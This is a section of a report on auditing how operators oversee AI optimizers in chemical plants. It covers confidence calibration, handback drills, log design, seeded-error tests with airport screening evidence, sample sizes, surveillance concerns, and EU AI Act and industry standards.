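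### Uncertainty flags

Engineers can test whether the AI's stated confidence matches outcomes by grouping recommendations with similar confidence and calculating the share that were right. If the AI marked 200 recommendations as 90% likely to be right and 164 were, the observed rate is 82%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 87%. The AI is probably overconfident, since 90% is above that interval. Engineers should repeat the test separately for periods after a change of feed or catalyst.

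The auditor also counts missed flags (wrong recommendations that were not flagged) and needless flags (correct recommendations that were flagged). In the earlier example with 19 flags a day, about 14 were needless. A needless flag is not necessarily a mistake, because among 100 flagged recommendations with a stated confidence of 60%, about 60 should turn out to be correct. If 95 do, the AI's stated confidence is too low.

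Warning time is the time between a flag appearing and the last moment a correction would still work. It was 30 minutes in the example with two disagreeing thermometers. The audit should report the shortest warning times as well as the average, because a few very late flags could account for most of the harm.

### Handback drills

A handback drill measures how long an operator takes to regain control and how far the process strays in the meantime. The clock should start when the handback is triggered, not when the operator acknowledges it. The log then records when the operator noticed, diagnosed the problem and acted, and when the process responded.

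Suppose eight operators practise the handback with the 13-minute time budget, and their corrections take effect after 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 19 minutes. Two of the eight would have let the reactor reach its limit, even though the average is just under 11 minutes. The peak temperature and the time spent outside the normal range add information beyond the response time. An operator who takes 12 minutes may hold the temperature almost steady, while one who takes 10 may let it climb to within a degree of the limit.

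The speed of an operator's first action is a poor measure of performance by itself. In the formaldehyde simulator, *Managing the unexpected* found no useful link between reaction time and whether participants dealt with the fault successfully.

Most drills belong in a simulator, where instructors can add a jammed valve or an alarm flood. On the real plant, engineers can switch to fallback control during steady running to test whether the watchdog works, the transfer is smooth and the notice appears on the operator's screen.

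### What the log must contain

An auditor can calculate these measures only if the plant has kept the right data:

| Log field | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as displayed, with its confidence, explanation, flag and time | Judging what the operator had to go on |
| The AI's version, input readings and their times | Finding stale data and comparing versions |
| Recommendations the AI withheld, with reasons | Auditing the confidence filter |
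| The operator's decision, its time, any reason given and the value entered | Acceptance, decision time and partial changes |
| Displays opened and the values they showed | Checks made |
| The setpoint read back from the control system | Confirming what took effect |
| Process readings, alarms and trips | Outcomes, warning time and deviation |
| Who or what controlled each part of the process | Handback times |
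| Whether the recommendation was a seeded error | Catch rate |
| The forecast without the recommendation | Estimating its effect |

Keeping a record of the recommendation as displayed matters because a later software version may show the same numbers with different wording, colours or rounding. Mermer and colleagues plan to attach the version and date of each source document to the assistant's answers. Without the version and date, an auditor might compare old advice with a procedure that has since changed.

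Much of this is technically easy to collect. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) includes logs from the formaldehyde simulator that record the text of each recommendation, whether the operator adopted it, which displays and procedures were open, and which controls were in manual. Participants often forgot to acknowledge suggestions, so an auditor should check the adoption field against the values participants entered.

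CISA advises companies to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, a setpoint the AI wrote may look like an operator's decision.

The last field in the table is the hardest to fill. "Without the recommendation" could mean that the setpoint stayed the same, or that the operator chose a new one unaided. A simulation can estimate what would have happened over a few hours in the first case, and engineers can test its accuracy against the results of actions operators took. If its temperature forecasts are typically off by 1 K, a predicted difference of 0.5 K between accepting and rejecting may be only forecast error, but a difference of 6 K is probably real. The estimate fails if the simulation leaves out a fault that affected the outcome, such as a blocked vent.

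To estimate what operators would have chosen unaided, the plant can hide a random selection of low-risk recommendations, log them and record what the operators do. This gives an average over many cases but can't establish for certain what would have happened in a particular case.

### Seeding errors safely

Seeded errors are safest in a simulator, and some are suitable only there. Instructors there can falsify a thermometer reading, suppress an alarm or recommend a dangerous setpoint. On the live plant, the auditor should change only the recommendation, because the operator needs true instrument readings to run the process. Live seeding can therefore test whether operators notice that a recommendation contradicts the readings, but not whether they would spot a faulty sensor.

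Auditors who seed false recommendations during live operation must also prevent them from being executed. The software tags the false recommendation, and the control system refuses any setpoint with that tag. Once the operator has accepted or rejected the recommendation, the screen reveals the test and shows the real one. The block works when operators accept with a button but not when they type in the value themselves, as they did during the trial at Yokkaichi, because a typed value has no tag. The false setpoint should therefore be wasteful rather than dangerous, in case the block fails. Auditors should not seed errors during alarms, start-ups, maintenance or shift changes, and an engineer who knows the test schedule should be able to cancel a test.

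In 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on an X-ray image and pressed a button that should have identified it as a test. The button did not respond, and officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*. That article and the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Glitch Blamed in Airport Bomb Scare* both report that the head of the US Transportation Security Administration blamed a software glitch. A plant needs a second way to confirm a test in case the first fails, such as a call to the engineer with the schedule. Until the operator has that confirmation, they should treat the recommendation as real, as the screener did.

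Seeding can also damage trust. If an optimizer makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the auditor plants 30 more, operators see 50 errors instead of 20. They may distrust good advice or dismiss a real error as "probably a test". Telling operators about the programme in advance, revealing every test immediately and reporting the optimizer's real error rate separately should reduce both problems. The extra failures may also make operators check more carefully, as Manzey's students did after seeing the aid fail.

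### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have far more experience of seeding than process plants do. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them, and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

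Screeners whose hit rate on projected threat images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through security. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure a real skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the projected images, so a seeded catch rate may overstate performance against real threats.

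One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for those projected onto bags. A plant can avoid obvious fakes by basing seeded errors on mistakes its optimizer has made and presenting them with the usual explanation and confidence figure.

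Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. This may keep operators alert, but their catch rate could fall once an audit ends. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe after the system tells them it contains no projected threat. An operator who learns that an odd recommendation was not a test might similarly conclude that it was sound.

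### How many seeded errors an audit needs

Suppose operators catch 24 of 30 seeded errors. The catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With *n* tests and an observed rate *p*, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The data are compatible with operators missing one error in ten or more than one in three. Catching 96 of 120 would narrow the interval to 72–86%, and 240 of 300 to 75–84%.

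Small samples are even worse at detecting change. If operators catch 24 of 30 errors one year and 18 of 30 the next, the detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, but a drop that large could still be due to chance. An audit would need about 80 seeded errors each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If five operators face six errors each and some operators are consistently better than others, the 30 results contain less information than 30 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same operator, they are equivalent to about 15 independent tests, and the interval widens to roughly 55–93%.

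Scoring individuals takes much longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 214 tests on average. The number needed rose as screeners improved, because their scores bunched near the top.

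At a plant that makes one recommendation an hour, an operator working 90 twelve-hour shifts in six months would see 1,080 recommendations. Seeding at the airport's rate of 2.9% would provide 31 tests. It would take about 19 months to reach 100 tests and over three years to reach 214, and by then the optimizer and the operator's habits might both have changed. Results pooled across the plant are therefore much more useful than individual scores.

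### Measuring reliance over repeated exposure

A single audit cannot show how an operator's behaviour changes with months of AI use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance accounted for such changes. They define four effects to measure. The illustrative figures below show how these would work for a year-long trial in a plant:

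| Crew's experience with the optimizer | Sound decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 85% |
| Receives it for the first time | 93% |
| Has had it all year | 88% |
| Had it for 11 months, then lost it | 79% |

The immediate effect of the optimizer is a gain of 8 percentage points (93 − 85). Habituation, the effect of getting used to it, is a loss of 5 points (88 − 93). Their sum, the global effect, is a gain of 3 points. An ordinary comparison of crews with and without the optimizer would show only this global effect. The skilling effect is the difference between crews who lose the optimizer and crews who never had it, a loss of 6 points (79 − 85).

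Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four by randomly assigning some people to have the aid throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. The software logs the recommendations it hides so that researchers can compare similar cases. Switching the aid on and off at random for each decision is simpler but can bias the results, because people's unaided decisions may already reflect what they have learned from the aid. Wang and Baiocchi show this with mathematics and simulations, not a trial.

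Their method was motivated by healthcare and does not transfer directly to a control room. It assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, that one person's exposure does not influence another's decisions, and that past decisions do not affect the outcome of the current one. But operators on a crew talk to each other, and a setpoint chosen at 10:00 still affects the reactor at 11:00. Few plants also have enough crews to fill all the groups. A more realistic version would assign whole crews at several plants and measure their decisions in a simulator that starts from the same state each time. A single plant could at least test its operators every year with and without the optimizer. Without a group that never had the optimizer, however, the plant could not separate the optimizer's effect from other changes.

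### Predicting operator failure from logs

Some researchers have used control-system logs to predict when an operator will fail. Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy for the formaldehyde plant's temperature fault, which sets off an alarm flood. Their hidden Markov model treats the logged readings and actions as signs of an unobserved state and estimates that state every second. One of the model's three states appeared in the runs that participants failed.

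The percentage makes this result look much stronger than it is. Abbas and colleagues identified the failure state by comparing the model's states with known outcomes, and when they report the result, they mention no test on people whose data the model had not used. An 18-minute run contains more than 1,000 seconds to classify but only one outcome, so many correct predictions can come from very few people. Accuracy can also be high if failure is rare. If the failure state covered 4% of the seconds, a model that never predicted failure would be right 96% of the time. Abbas and colleagues write that the model could forecast failure "well in advance", but they give no typical warning time there.

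*Managing the unexpected* used more participants and a better test, analysing 87 people in three fault scenarios and averaging the results over 1,000 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The best model was 89.5% accurate and identified 77.8% of the failures. When it predicted a failure, it was right 83.8% of the time.

The number of alarms and the type of fault best predicted the outcome. Nearly everyone handled the pressure fault, while most people failed the temperature fault. Based on the published success rates, predicting failure in every temperature run would be right about 82% of the time, so the logs of operators' behaviour added fairly little. The model also counted alarms over the whole run, and the researchers defined failure in the temperature fault as reaching a particular high-temperature alarm, so the data used to predict the outcome already included part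 of it. A control room would need predictions based only on what had happened so far, tested on operators and faults that the model had not seen.

Neither study shows that logs can reveal deference, because the experiment included no deliberately wrong advice. A sound model of this kind might help a plant decide when to call a second operator, but auditors would still need to test operators with deliberately wrong advice.

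### Worker surveillance

Operators may reasonably object that such an audit records every click, pause and mistake. Managers could use the data to discipline people or to blame an operator after an accident. Abbas and colleagues suggest that supervisors could receive predictions about an operator's performance, but acknowledge that disclosing an operator's state raises ethical questions. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and European rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold.

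Surveillance can also distort the measurements. Operators who know that managers count how many displays they open can open them all without reading them. If managers track rejections, operators can reject a few harmless recommendations to look vigilant. The audit would then show an improvement while oversight stayed the same or got worse.

The objection is persuasive against individual scores, which are also too imprecise to justify discipline, but less so against measuring the plant as a whole. Without an audit, operators can remain responsible for catching errors even when the screen, the workload or the optimizer's pace makes that almost impossible. A plant could report results by site, let operators see their own records, give trainers access only for coaching, and delete identifying details after a fixed period. Operators' representatives should help set these rules before logging begins.

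### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

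Awareness alone would be a weak safeguard, since warnings made little difference in the experiments on wrong advice. An on-screen notice might help a provider comply with that part of the article, but it would not show that oversight is effective. Results from seeded-error tests would be strong evidence of effectiveness, although the Act does not require such tests or set a minimum catch rate.

Other articles support the audit more directly. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and their instructions must state how accurate the systems are. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for most of the comparisons above, so a plant that wants to measure changes in reliance should keep the relevant records for years.

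Many industrial optimizers will not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that protects a power station's boiler could qualify, but software that only reduces its fuel use probably would not. Chemical production in general is not listed, but an AI at a chemical plant could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that an outside body must assess. It is unclear whether an optimizer is high-risk if it has no safety function but could endanger people if it failed.

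The Act also treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. A tool that predicts which operators will fail could therefore face stricter rules than the optimizer they supervise.

These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and worker evaluation, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

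### Government guidance and industry standards

CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary but closer to what auditors need. It recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, auditing regularly, and comparing the rates of false and true alarms. It advises companies to train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control. It also suggests that contracts require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. CISA notes that current international AI standards mainly suit office IT, so plants cannot expect any single standard to cover all of this.

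Functional-safety standards apply to the protective systems around the optimizer. IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires companies to test these systems, audit their procedures and train operators. It also requires them to compare how often the plant calls on a safety function with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. This comparison could reveal that operators are deferring to the optimizer. If the analysis assumed 0.19 demands on the shutdown a year, as with the careful operator in the acetone example, two demands within a year would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But the warning would come only after bad setpoints had passed both the operator and the alarm response.

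The alarm-management standards IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 require plants to document each alarm's purpose and the operator's response, monitor alarm rates and audit the system. They define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. An uncertainty flag with a deadline arguably meets that definition, so it would need a documented response and would count towards the operator's alarm load.

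| Source | Operators' decisions | Flags | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Competent overseers who can override the AI, support for awareness of automation bias, and logs | Stated accuracy, but no flag test | A way to stop safely, but no timed drill |
| CISA, voluntary | Logs, and training to check output independently | False alarms compared with true ones | Thresholds and procedures for returning to non-AI control |
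| IEC 61511 | Training, and records of demands on safety systems | No direct requirement | Tests of automatic safety functions, but not of AI handback |
| IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 | Documented alarm responses and training | Alarm rates, if flags count as alarms | Documented response, if the handback notice is an alarm |

None of these four sources requires a plant to measure what share of wrong recommendations its operators catch, so a regulator or insurer that wants an estimate has to ask for it separately.
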